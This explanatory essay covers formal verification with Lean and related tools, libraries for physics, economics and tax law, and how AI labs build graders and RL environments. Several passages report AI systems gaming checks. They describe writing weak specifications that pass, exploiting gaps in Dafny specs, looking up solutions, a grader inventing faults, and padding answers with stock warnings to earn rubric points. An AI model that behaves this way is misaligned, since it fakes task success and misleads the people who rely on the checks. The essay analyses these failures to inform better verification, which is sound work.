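So far, agents write specifications much less reliably than proofs. In SysMoBench, a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading models described real distributed systems in the specification language TLA+. Nearly all the specifications had correct syntax, but only about 46% matched how the code behaved. When asked to specify etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the research paper behind etcd's algorithm. That specification passed every check even though it had little to do with etcd's code.

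Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study of specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust. The AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and sometimes rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures. An agent rewarded for completing a proof has a further incentive to weaken the statement.

Researchers are therefore looking for ways to measure a specification's strength. *DafnyCert* (2026), for example, concerns certifying the strength of Dafny specifications. A simple check is to compare the outputs a specification permits with known correct answers. For the inputs 3 and 5, the full specification of `larger` permits only 5, while the weak one also permits 6, 8 and 100. A program can run this comparison on thousands of examples. Tests, which proofs were meant to improve on, can therefore be used to check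 the specification.

Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The description could have been wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

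None of these checks can find a requirement that nobody thought of. They are most useful when a trusted implementation or a set of correct answers already exists, and a new program often has neither.

### Who pays

Most of the money comes from organizations that software errors could harm in specific ways. Amazon verifies Cedar, the language it and other companies use to write access rules, and proved an important property of Cedar's rule checker in 18 person-days. Google is building Anneal, a tool for the parts of Rust programs where the compiler's safety guarantees don't apply. Those parts account for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. The Ethereum Foundation supported the SP1 work because an error in such a system can directly cost its users money. Public research grants also fund some of this work, and the Australian Research Council paid for seL4's integrity proof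 on RISC-V.

Open-source libraries are harder to fund because nobody in particular is responsible for them, even though everybody uses them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted, among the lower-risk but still costly bets. It also calls for more benchmarks and for tools that fit into programmers' ordinary work. Anthropic and Theorem produced their first round of proofs without asking anything of the libraries' developers, but every new release will need its proof repaired or replaced. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that must fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

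## Physics, economics and law: checking derivations in other fields

In physics and economics, Lean can check the derivation that leads from a model's assumptions to its consequences. It can't check the model against the world, whereas engineers can test a specification by running the program it describes.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, illustrate this with a very small theory. They define a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, then define its kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove that this is never negative. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but it can't check whether ½mv² is the right formula. The formula works for a thrown ball and fails for an electron near the speed of light, but the proof is valid in both cases.

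A physicist who wants to rely on such a theorem has to know whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement expresses the intended argument, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. Lean settles only the first. Mathematicians also have to check that a formal statement says what they intended, as OpenAI's manuscripts showed, but they don't have to test a result like Fermat's Last Theorem against observations.

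Krippendorf and colleagues recommend writing physical assumptions into each theorem as hypotheses, so that the theorem has the form "if the model has these properties, then this result follows". They advise against declaring the assumptions as Lean axioms, because the axioms might contradict each other.

### A library for physics

Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean, was formed in March 2026 when PhysLean merged with *Quantum Information in Lean*. Its topics range from the twin paradox in special relativity to string theory. Its rules restrict the library to mainstream physics and require contributors to document every definition in physical terms. The rules don't impose a single set of axioms, so one contributor can start from a fundamental theory and another from the equations of a particular model.

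Physlib has seven maintainers and is independent of any company. Unlike Mathlib, it has no paid reviewers. A separate section, PhyslibAlpha, accepts large or AI-generated contributions after a brief review, but the maintainers don't promise to repair them when they break.

Physics statements tend to rest on many definitions. When Yanahama and Sannai tried their tool on Physlib, a person still had to read 94 items for the statement of Wick's theorem, which simplifies calculations in quantum field theory, compared with five for Carleson's theorem.

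One of the hardest results in the library is the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which describes how well an experimenter can tell quantum states apart. People found a gap in its original proof without using Lean, and two researchers published a new proof in 2024. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati checked the new proof in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) and corrected some minor imprecisions.

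### The two-Higgs-doublet error

A more serious error came to light in 2026. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, adds a second. The model's potential gives the energy for each combination of values of the two fields. Physicists call the potential stable if the energy never falls below some fixed number.

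In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a condition for stability that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found that the condition is wrong. Whenever the fields are not both zero, the potential can be written as

$$V = K_0\,J_2(\mathbf{k}) + K_0^2\,J_4(\mathbf{k}).$$

Here K₀ is a positive number that measures the overall strength of the fields. The vector **k** has three components and length at most 1. It describes how the two fields relate to each other, and one can think of it as a direction. The functions J₂ and J₄ depend on the model's parameters.

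The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable if and only if every direction **k** satisfies

$$J_4(\mathbf{k}) > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \big(J_4(\mathbf{k}) = 0 \ \text{and}\ J_2(\mathbf{k}) \ge 0\big).$$

The condition gives the energy a lowest value in each direction, but stability requires a single lower bound that holds for all of the infinitely many directions. In any one direction, if J₄ is positive, the squared term eventually dominates as K₀ increases, so the energy can't fall forever. If J₄ is zero, only the first term remains, and it can't be negative.

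Tooby-Smith's counterexample is a potential with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the 2006 condition, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ has to be 0. Now take the directions **k** = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) and let the angle θ shrink:

| θ (radians) | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest energy in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.199 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | about −25 |
| 0.02 | −0.020 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | about −2,500 |
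| 0.002 | −0.002 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | about −250,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every direction has a lowest energy, but these values fall without limit as θ approaches 0, so the potential is unstable.

Tooby-Smith found the mistake by accident. The plan was to add some standard results to Physlib as a "tick-box exercise", and the 2006 paper seemed easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong. On paper it is easy to mistake "bounded in every direction" for "bounded". The Lean definition of stability starts with "there exists a number c such that, for all values of the fields", so anyone proving stability has to supply c before considering any particular direction, but the 2006 condition doesn't provide such a number.

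The corrected condition does. The potential is stable if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every direction,

$$J_4(\mathbf{k}) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(J_2(\mathbf{k}) < 0 \ \Rightarrow\ J_2(\mathbf{k})^2 \le 4c\,J_4(\mathbf{k})\big).$$

When J₂ is negative, the lowest energy in a direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), so the new condition requires that none of these values be below −c. It is harder to use than the old one, because the physicist has to find c. Tooby-Smith believes it is an open question whether a simpler correct condition exists.

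The error makes the paper's main stability theorem false, but it probably affects few later results. It concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many authors consider only the J₄ part, where the paper's conclusions still hold.

To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, this was the first time formalization revealed a non-trivial error in a physics paper. The paper was also one of the first research papers anyone tried to formalize, which Tooby-Smith considers a worrying sign for the rest of the literature. One paper can't support an estimate of the error rate, but the case would be less worrying if someone had picked the paper because it looked suspicious.

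People wrote and checked the Lean code without extensive use of AI. Only experiments can decide whether a second Higgs doublet exists, but the corrected theorem holds either way.

### EconLib and Aumann's theorem

Axiom, the start-up behind AxiomProver, is building a library of economic theory called EconLib with the Harvard economist Scott Kominers. The library is to be public, and other economists will be able to extend it. Lichtenberg (2026) announced the project in Fortune on 1 June, in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*. Axiom had raised $200 million from investors in March.

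Its first result concerns a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 about two rational people who start with the same probabilities for everything (a "common prior") and then learn different things. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal.

The usual argument is short. Let C be everything that is still possible given the two people's common knowledge.

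1. Whatever Ann has privately learned within C, she puts the chance of rain at some fixed number, say 70%. Averaged over all the possibilities in C, her estimate is therefore also 70%.
2. By the same reasoning, if Bob's estimate is always 60%, his average over C is 60%.
3. With a common prior, Ann and Bob must assign rain the same probability given C, so 70% and 60% can't both be right.

When Axiom's system formalized the theorem, it flagged that Aumann had relied on underlying structures without proving what he needed about them. The colleagues Kominers consulted assumed Aumann knew this. According to Axiom Math's project repository, *Agree to Disagree*, people cleaned up AxiomProver's output to produce the final version.

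The theorem is true, and the gap was in what Aumann had left unstated. Fortune's coverage made this sound worse than it was. An earlier version of the article had the headline *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years*, and the later version still says that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem before Axiom.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the formalization at a workshop for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary. In the comments on his *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked what the formalization had taught anyone, since economists had always known that the theorem needs a common prior. A reader correctly replied that the theorem doesn't need a full common prior. Ann and Bob only have to agree on the probability of rain given C, which is all that step 3 of the argument uses. The formalization made this hidden detail explicit, which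 is useful but a much smaller achievement than repairing a broken theorem.

Checking the proof also doesn't show that the theorem's premises hold. Aaronson points out that the two people must share a prior, be perfectly honest and rational, and each know all this about the other, know that the other knows it, and so on. He doubts that this often happens. Li likewise formalized the theorem that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, but it takes experiments to find out whether real people's preferences obey those axioms.

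### Where an antitrust argument leaves the model

Kominers hopes EconLib will help in antitrust law, where economists argue about the models behind the measures in official merger guidelines. A formal library could make each model's assumptions explicit before anyone chooses a measure.

A common measure of market concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. If two firms with shares a and b merge, it rises by

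$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab.$$

Lean can prove this in one line. Suppose two cola makers want to merge, and each has 30% of cola sales but only 5% of all soft-drink sales. Concentration rises by 1,800 points if the market is cola and by 50 if it is soft drinks. The derivation is the same in both cases, and the two sides in court would argue about which market to use.

Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean in antitrust work, says the big antitrust disputes are about how to define the market and who the competitors are, which he doesn't think AI can formalize yet. In the appeal over Google's search business, he says, people are parsing the exact words of an earlier decision about Microsoft. Albrecht would still find a Lean library for economic theory useful, because economists could build on each other's results.

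### Twenty papers by one researcher

More economics is available in a library that Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech built with AI. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) reports 20 fully formalized papers and 4 partly formalized ones as of July, with 986,391 lines of Lean in total. The papers cover topics such as auctions, college admissions, voting and ratings, and Garg co-wrote 14 of the 20. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote all the Lean. At list prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost around $16,000, or roughly $900 a paper, but someone at OpenAI provided the subscription for free.

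The amount of Lean code varies widely between papers. Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable marriages needs only 388 lines of its own, because the basic theory of matching is now in the shared part of the library. A paper on surge pricing for drivers needs 142,948 lines, mostly because it uses continuous probability, which is laborious to formalize in Lean.

Garg found no fatal mistakes. One printed bound appears to be off by a factor of 2, and a claim that one quantity is strictly smaller needs an assumption the paper left out. Some true theorems had incorrect proofs, which the agent replaced. Garg wonders what authors should do about such findings. Publishing a correction for every one would overwhelm economists.

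The weak point is the translation into Lean. The 20 finished papers contain 704 statements by the library's count, and people had reviewed only 10 of them, all from the same paper. Language models compared the rest with the originals, but these were agents of the same kind as the translator and could repeat its mistakes. Most economists can't check the translations because they don't read Lean. Garg quotes the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options, and admits to being unsure whether it is right.

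*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a different library with the same name. By Garg's account, experts in both Lean and economics write its main definitions, and AI helps with the proofs. This is slower, but it gives economists more reason to trust the result.

The mathematical finance library formal-mathfin records 804 results and marks 19 of them as proving less than the theorem they are named after. Such labels are useful because a theorem's name can be misleading. For example, Krippendorf and colleagues describe formal "physical laws" that hold only because somebody wrote the law into a definition.

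### Statistics

StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics, launched in June 2026, according to Lean FRO. It is still at an early stage. Reservoir lists 17 releases from July to late November, all numbered 0.1.0. A second library, StatsMLlib, has 90 modules on probability, high-dimensional statistics and the theory of machine learning. It is unclear who funds either library.

Statistics makes the gap between derivation and premises easy to measure. Suppose a researcher estimates the average blood pressure of a population from 100 patients. For normally distributed readings with a known spread σ, a standard theorem says that the interval

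$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{100}}$$

contains the true average 95% of the time, provided that the readings are independent. Lean could check a proof of this. But if a clerical error recorded 50 patients twice each, the interval would contain the true average only about 83% of the time. The theorem would still be true, and only someone who inspected the data could find the problem.

### Tax law as code

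Governments already turn some laws into software because they have to calculate millions of tax bills and benefit payments. France's tax authority computes income tax with a program in its own language, called M, which dates from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the program had become hard to maintain and that the authority relied on workarounds to add changes in the law. The researchers reverse-engineered the system's rules and built an open-source replacement for the compiler.

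A related paper, *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*, defines exactly what programs in M compute and tests that definition against data published by the tax authority. It also presents a prototype that uses an automatic solver to infer general properties of the tax. This could show, for example, whether a pay rise can ever leave a household with less money after tax.

A formal description of this kind captures what the government's program does, which may not match the law. The programming language Catala addresses this by placing the law's text beside the code, so lawyers and programmers can check each passage together. One of its creators, Denis Merigoux, worked on it at Inria, a French public research institute. Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* reports that the project won the 2026 prize from among 48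 applications.

*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) uses the example of Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on a home if the seller owned it and used it as a "principal residence" for at least two of the five years before the sale. The periods don't have to be continuous, so someone who lived there for 14 months, rented the house out for two years and returned for 11 months qualifies, with 25 months in total. A program can add up the months for any pattern of dates.

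The program can't decide what counts as a principal residence. If the seller spent half of each week in the house and the other half in a city flat, two officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about which was the principal residence. The program needs that answer as an input, and it will calculate the tax correctly from either answer. Lawmakers could replace the phrase with a count of nights, but that would change the law.

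### The case for these libraries, and the objections

Krippendorf and colleagues argue that physics needs formal libraries because an AI system can produce in minutes a derivation that takes an expert days to check. A library would also let physicists reuse each other's results. Electromagnetism, for instance, has several mathematical descriptions, and once somebody proves that two of them agree, results from one carry over to the other. Their most ambitious goal is to prove statements about whole classes of theories, such as that no theory of a certain kind can explain dark matter. Testing individual examples can't establish such a statement.

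A library could also supply a training signal. When an AI system writes a physics derivation in ordinary language, a person usually judges it. With the right definitions in Lean, a laboratory could reward valid derivations automatically, as it does in mathematics. But if the model could choose the assumptions, it could pick ones that make the theorem easy, much as Tan's models exploited weak specifications. People would have to set the assumptions first, so the reward would teach the model to reason from them but not how to choose them.

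So far, these libraries seem to have been more useful for testing AI than for training it. *Lean4Physics* (2025) tests language models on college-level physics, using its own separate library, also called PhysLib. Axiom says in *The mathematician's toolbox* that it uses its Lean service to train its models, but doesn't say whether the training includes any economics. Garg hopes that AI provers will use EconCSLib to find new results.

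One objection is that deduction is only a small part of the difficulty in many fields. This is convincing for antitrust cases and much of the law, where people mostly argue about facts and the meaning of words. Krippendorf and colleagues go further and say that formalizing a subject like history could do harm, because it would give conclusions unwarranted certification. The objection is much weaker for theoretical physics, where derivations are long and, as the Higgs case shows, an error can remain in a standard reference for twenty years.

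Specialists would also have to agree on definitions first. Physics papers rarely separate definitions, assumptions and results the way mathematics papers do, so the hardest step is often working out what to formalize. Physlib partly avoids the problem by accepting several starting points, which works when they are different descriptions of the same thing. This doesn't help with a legal term like "the relevant market", because the outcome of a case depends on choosing one definition.

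The shortage of people may be the most pressing problem. Physlib has a quarter as many maintainers as Mathlib. AI now produces formal proofs quickly, so contributors get less credit for them. Reviewing and organizing take most of the maintainers' time but earn little recognition. Krippendorf and colleagues want academic incentives to change.

The few people available are also divided among competing projects. By late 2026 Lean had at least three libraries for economics, two with the same name, and two for statistics. Mathlib's contributors, by contrast, worked on a single library. Garg has discussed closer collaboration with Bei's team and hopes to use their definitions.

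## Is checkability a property of a field or a result of investment?

Physlib and EconLib exist because a few people decided to build them, and most other fields have nothing similar yet. Writers on AI disagree about how much such decisions matter. Some think certain tasks are easy to check by nature and that AI will master those first. Others think that people build checkers, so whoever pays for them decides what AI learns. A more cautious view is that investment can make checking cheaper, but only where people already agree on what counts as correct.

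### The verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts with everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

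Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem that meets five conditions within a few years. The table applies the conditions to mathematical proofs, before and after Lean:

| Wei's condition | Proof on paper | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes |
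| A check takes seconds | No; the Kepler proof took eight years to appear in full | Usually |
| Many checks can run at once | No; each proof needs its own expert referees | Yes |
| The verdict tracks quality closely | Mostly, though referees miss errors | Yes, for the formal statement |
| Solutions can be ranked | Partly, by judgement | No; a proof passes or fails |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He wrote that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether somebody could specify the job's steps, as with bookkeeping. Now, he argued, the best predictor is whether an AI system can practise the job, which means it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Without that, developers have to hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over, or fall back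 on weaker methods such as imitation.

AI improved very fast at mathematics and programming, as both writers would expect. But one of Wei's arguments is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones were easy to verify. Wei also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks include hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, so they can't show whether AI improves more slowly on those tasks.

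The table shows a different difficulty with the law, which describes what happens once a field has a good check but can't be used to predict which fields could have one. Mathematicians had agreed on their rules for a century, and one asymmetry is inherent to the subject, since a program can check a fully written-out proof line by line, but no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Proofs on paper still failed the conditions on speed and scale, and they meet those conditions now because people wrote Lean and Mathlib.

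Wei would probably accept this, since the essay has a section on making tasks easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes competition problems easier to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code.

Karpathy has since added a second factor. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an interview he published, Karpathy (2026) attributes the uneven abilities of AI models to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which he puts down to somebody at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to the training set. Chess was equally easy to check before and after, so verifiability alone can't explain the improvement.

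The newsletter TheSequence goes further and treats verifiability as one of several properties that make a field easy for AI. Mathematics, code and board games have all of them, whereas robotics and open-ended office work have only one or two. A good checker may therefore not be enough. The law is also harder to test, because the fields with the best checkers have other advantages too.

### Who pays for the checks

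AI laboratories now buy checks on models' work in large numbers. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people who build or use "reinforcement learning environments", which are settings in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in an environment consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. For example, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

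The interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That sum is about 25 times the total known gifts for Lean, Mathlib and related work since 2021.

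The buyers choose fields where the work is valuable and somebody can measure it. Mathematics and coding came first, and by the time of the interviews the fastest growth was in office work such as filing expense reports. One interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking", although its tasks are among the easiest to produce. But the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris told AFP that the laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

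One of the boldest statements of this view is *RL Environments are the new data labelling*, from mtrajan's personal newsletter. In it, mtrajan argues that whoever defines what "correct" means for medical diagnosis, legal reasoning or chip design opens that subject to every AI model. But these fields differ in how well their answers can be checked. Engineers can simulate a chip, while a later biopsy can settle only some diagnoses. A company can define correct legal reasoning for a training set, but judges don't have to follow that definition.

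Philanthropists also choose which fields get tools. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, the incubator behind Lean FRO, to pay for research tools that universities and companies have little reason to build. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) write that such a project usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff, costs $20 million to $50 million and lasts three to seven years. They estimate that science has 100 to 200 gaps that such projects could fill. Filling them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion at those prices. By comparison, Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026 alone.

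Marblestone and colleagues say they backed Lean on a "hunch" that tools for mathematics would be useful far outside the field. They saw Lean as a way for mathematicians to trust each other's proofs, and its importance for AI became clear only later. Their account supports the view that funders can change which fields have good checks, but it also shows that a funder may not know in advance what a check will be useful for.

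But spending more money can't shorten every check. A trial of the bison diet has to run long enough to show whether the diet makes people healthier. Researchers could get a faster result by measuring cholesterol after a month, but that would only tell them whether the diet changes cholesterol.

### Whether agreement has to come first

Mathematicians agreed on what a proof is long before anyone funded Lean. If every field needs such agreement first, investment can only make it easier to apply a standard that already exists.

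Keles argues that a machine can check facts about a program, but a person has to decide which facts to check. Keles asks readers to think of any system they have worked on and whether two people would have written exactly the same tests for it, and for most software two people would not.

Several cases fit this view. Microsoft can verify SymCrypt fully because published standards define what each routine should compute. Lean can prove the formula for market concentration but can't determine what the market is, and no amount of funding would change that. Even the success that opens Marblestone and colleagues' article fits, because biologists agreed on what a correct DNA sequence was before sequencing became more than 500,000 times cheaper in two decades.

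Other cases don't fit as well, because people sometimes create the standard too. Nobody could have proved that code follows the zlib format until somebody wrote the format down. After Russell's paradox, mathematicians had to create new rules for mathematics, which took several years but much less work than Lean.

People who stand to lose from a new definition will resist it, however well funded it is. Programmers adopted the zlib format because they wanted their programs to read each other's files, and any clear definition would have worked. But if a count of nights replaced the phrase "principal residence" in the tax rule, some sellers would gain an exemption and others would lose one.

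The cautious view is right about law and antitrust but too strict as a general rule. A funder can pay people to develop a standard as well as to automate it. This succeeds if the people who care about the answer accept that the new standard captures a version of their old question, as mathematicians accepted axioms for sets.

### Graders built from written criteria

Karpathy thinks that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent". He suggests that a council of language models could judge even writing. Laboratories already use language models as graders where no exact check exists. People write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a model checks which of them an answer meets.

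In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker argues that a model has great difficulty finding its own mistakes in something like a slide deck, so a human has to supply the criteria, much as a professor writes a marking scheme for essays. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

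The score becomes a reward by simple arithmetic. If criterion *j* is worth *w*ⱼ points, and *v*ⱼ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, a typical reward is

$$r = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\Big).$$

Suppose a patient describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm, and a model writes four answers. The criteria and points here are invented:

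| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient not to drive | 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explains why the symptoms are worrying | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.47 |

The average reward is 0.56. GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem, makes answers A and B more likely, D slightly less likely and C much less likely. A pass/fail check that required full marks would have given B, C and D the same reward. Rubrics can rank imperfect answers, so they meet the one condition on Wei's list that Lean does not meet.

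Rubrics also give a model more ways to cheat. The criteria may leave something out, and the judge may misapply them. A model trained on thousands of medical rubrics could learn to add stock warnings to every answer, since a warning often earns points and rarely loses any. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment. One said that models had looked up solutions online or, in coding tasks, found the answer in later versions of the same project. Another said that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

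It is hard to measure how much of a model's improvement under a rubric is real. A laboratory that trains on medical criteria will often test the result with similar criteria, and a habit that fools one grader may fool the other. Mathematics is a better place to look because an independent check exists. Three experiments described earlier give a mixed picture:

- **DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025)** trained on the verdicts of a model that had learned from experts' scores. It reached 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, so a trained grader can produce very large gains. But the grader could earn full reward while inventing faults in a proof, and DeepSeek had to train another model to catch this.
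- **FormalRewardBench (2026)** tested judges without training anything on their verdicts. The best one picked the correct proof consistently in 59.8% of pairs.
- **Tan's experiment with Dafny (2026)** used an exact checker with badly written criteria. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, largely because the models exploited gaps in the specifications.

Tan's result suggests that better judges will not be enough, because even a judge that never made a mistake would reward an answer that met the criteria without serving their purpose.

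A judge's errors also matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and a judge accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 100 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so 83% of the rewards go to wrong proofs. Training then makes the mistakes in those proofs more common. Requiring three judges to agree would reduce the 495 to about one if their errors were unrelated, but would not reduce it at all if they all accepted the same wrong proofs.

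Real judges are closer to the second case. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with promising arguments. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as settling whether an argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. Lean's kernel has also accepted false proofs, but only because of rare bugs that developers could then fix.

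Checking a proof with Lean also costs less than having a model judge it, though a cheaper judge would narrow the gap. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens per verdict costs 4 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million tokens. If Lean needed a minute of processor time for each proof, at an assumed 5 cents an hour, the check would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The tasks cost far more than the verdicts. At $1 to $3 per TPU-hour, AlphaProof's formal statements cost 3 to 9 cents each to produce, and DeepMind could train even on the wrong ones. A task from an environment company costs thousands of times as much, and a wrong one may do harm. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, and a bad task can waste all of it. But the comparison makes Lean look cheaper than it is, since other people had already built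 the library and written the problems. A hospital that wants to train a model to answer patients has no such library or set of problems, and for now a rubric is probably its best option.

### When the check replaces the goal

All these graders reward only what they measure. Karpathy complains that AI-written code often works but is bloated and full of copied passages, perhaps because nothing in training rewards elegance. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly says that many solutions can pass the same unit tests even though some are much better designed than others.

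Mathematicians made the objection most forcefully. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026. Three days later, Tao (2026) posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including himself, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

The declaration's signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them was only ever a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that if AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and rush out the answers, nobody will do that work, and students will lose problems that would have taught them to think. They also object that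 hurried announcements fail to credit earlier work.

The declaration doesn't mention Lean, but the separation between proof and understanding is easy to see in Lean. Kevin Buzzard learned essentially no mathematics from 13 million lines of checked code about Fermat's Last Theorem. AlphaProof's reward was higher for shorter proofs and didn't depend on clarity. Human mathematicians usually had to understand a problem deeply to solve it, so journals and prize committees could reward the solution and get the understanding as well. The day before the declaration, Tao wrote that AI tools can reach the official goal without taking the slow path on which people learn.

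An anecdote from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, shows what a checker misses. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61, which in turn have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the next row is 6 and 6. The attempt came nowhere near a proof and would have scored zero in Lean, but it helped Gowers understand polynomials when they came up at school.

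In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disputes the declaration's account of what mathematics is for. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and places himself among those whose temperament the declaration seems to imply is wrong. This is a good objection to the claim that understanding is the one true goal, but it doesn't remove the worry about training students, which affects both groups.

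Two more replies appeared together in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and that building on machine-checked proofs would extend that habit. He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, a once-celebrated skill that satellite navigation made unnecessary. Sailors only needed to know their ship's position, so the comparison suits an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true. It suits the signatories less well because they want to know why the theorem holds.

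M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames mathematics' own institutions. Universities counted papers and journals competed for results long before AI could produce either. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then complain when machines produce it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

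Doğan's criticism is hard to answer, and it points to a remedy that doesn't require AI companies to change anything. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes one version in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He asks universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody could have thought of an idea. A motivated explanation presents the problem before the definition, whereas a proof may open with a definition it doesn't explain. It may even begin with a wrong idea and then correct it.

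Sanderson writes that there "will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but offers a looser test of whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. Sanderson considers the answer close enough to a yes or no for practical use. A committee could apply this test, as could a language model with a rubric. A model trained on it might learn to supply a plausible origin for every idea, whether or not that helped readers. One way to check whether an explanation helped would be to see if readers could then solve a related problem, but this would take far longer than running Lean.
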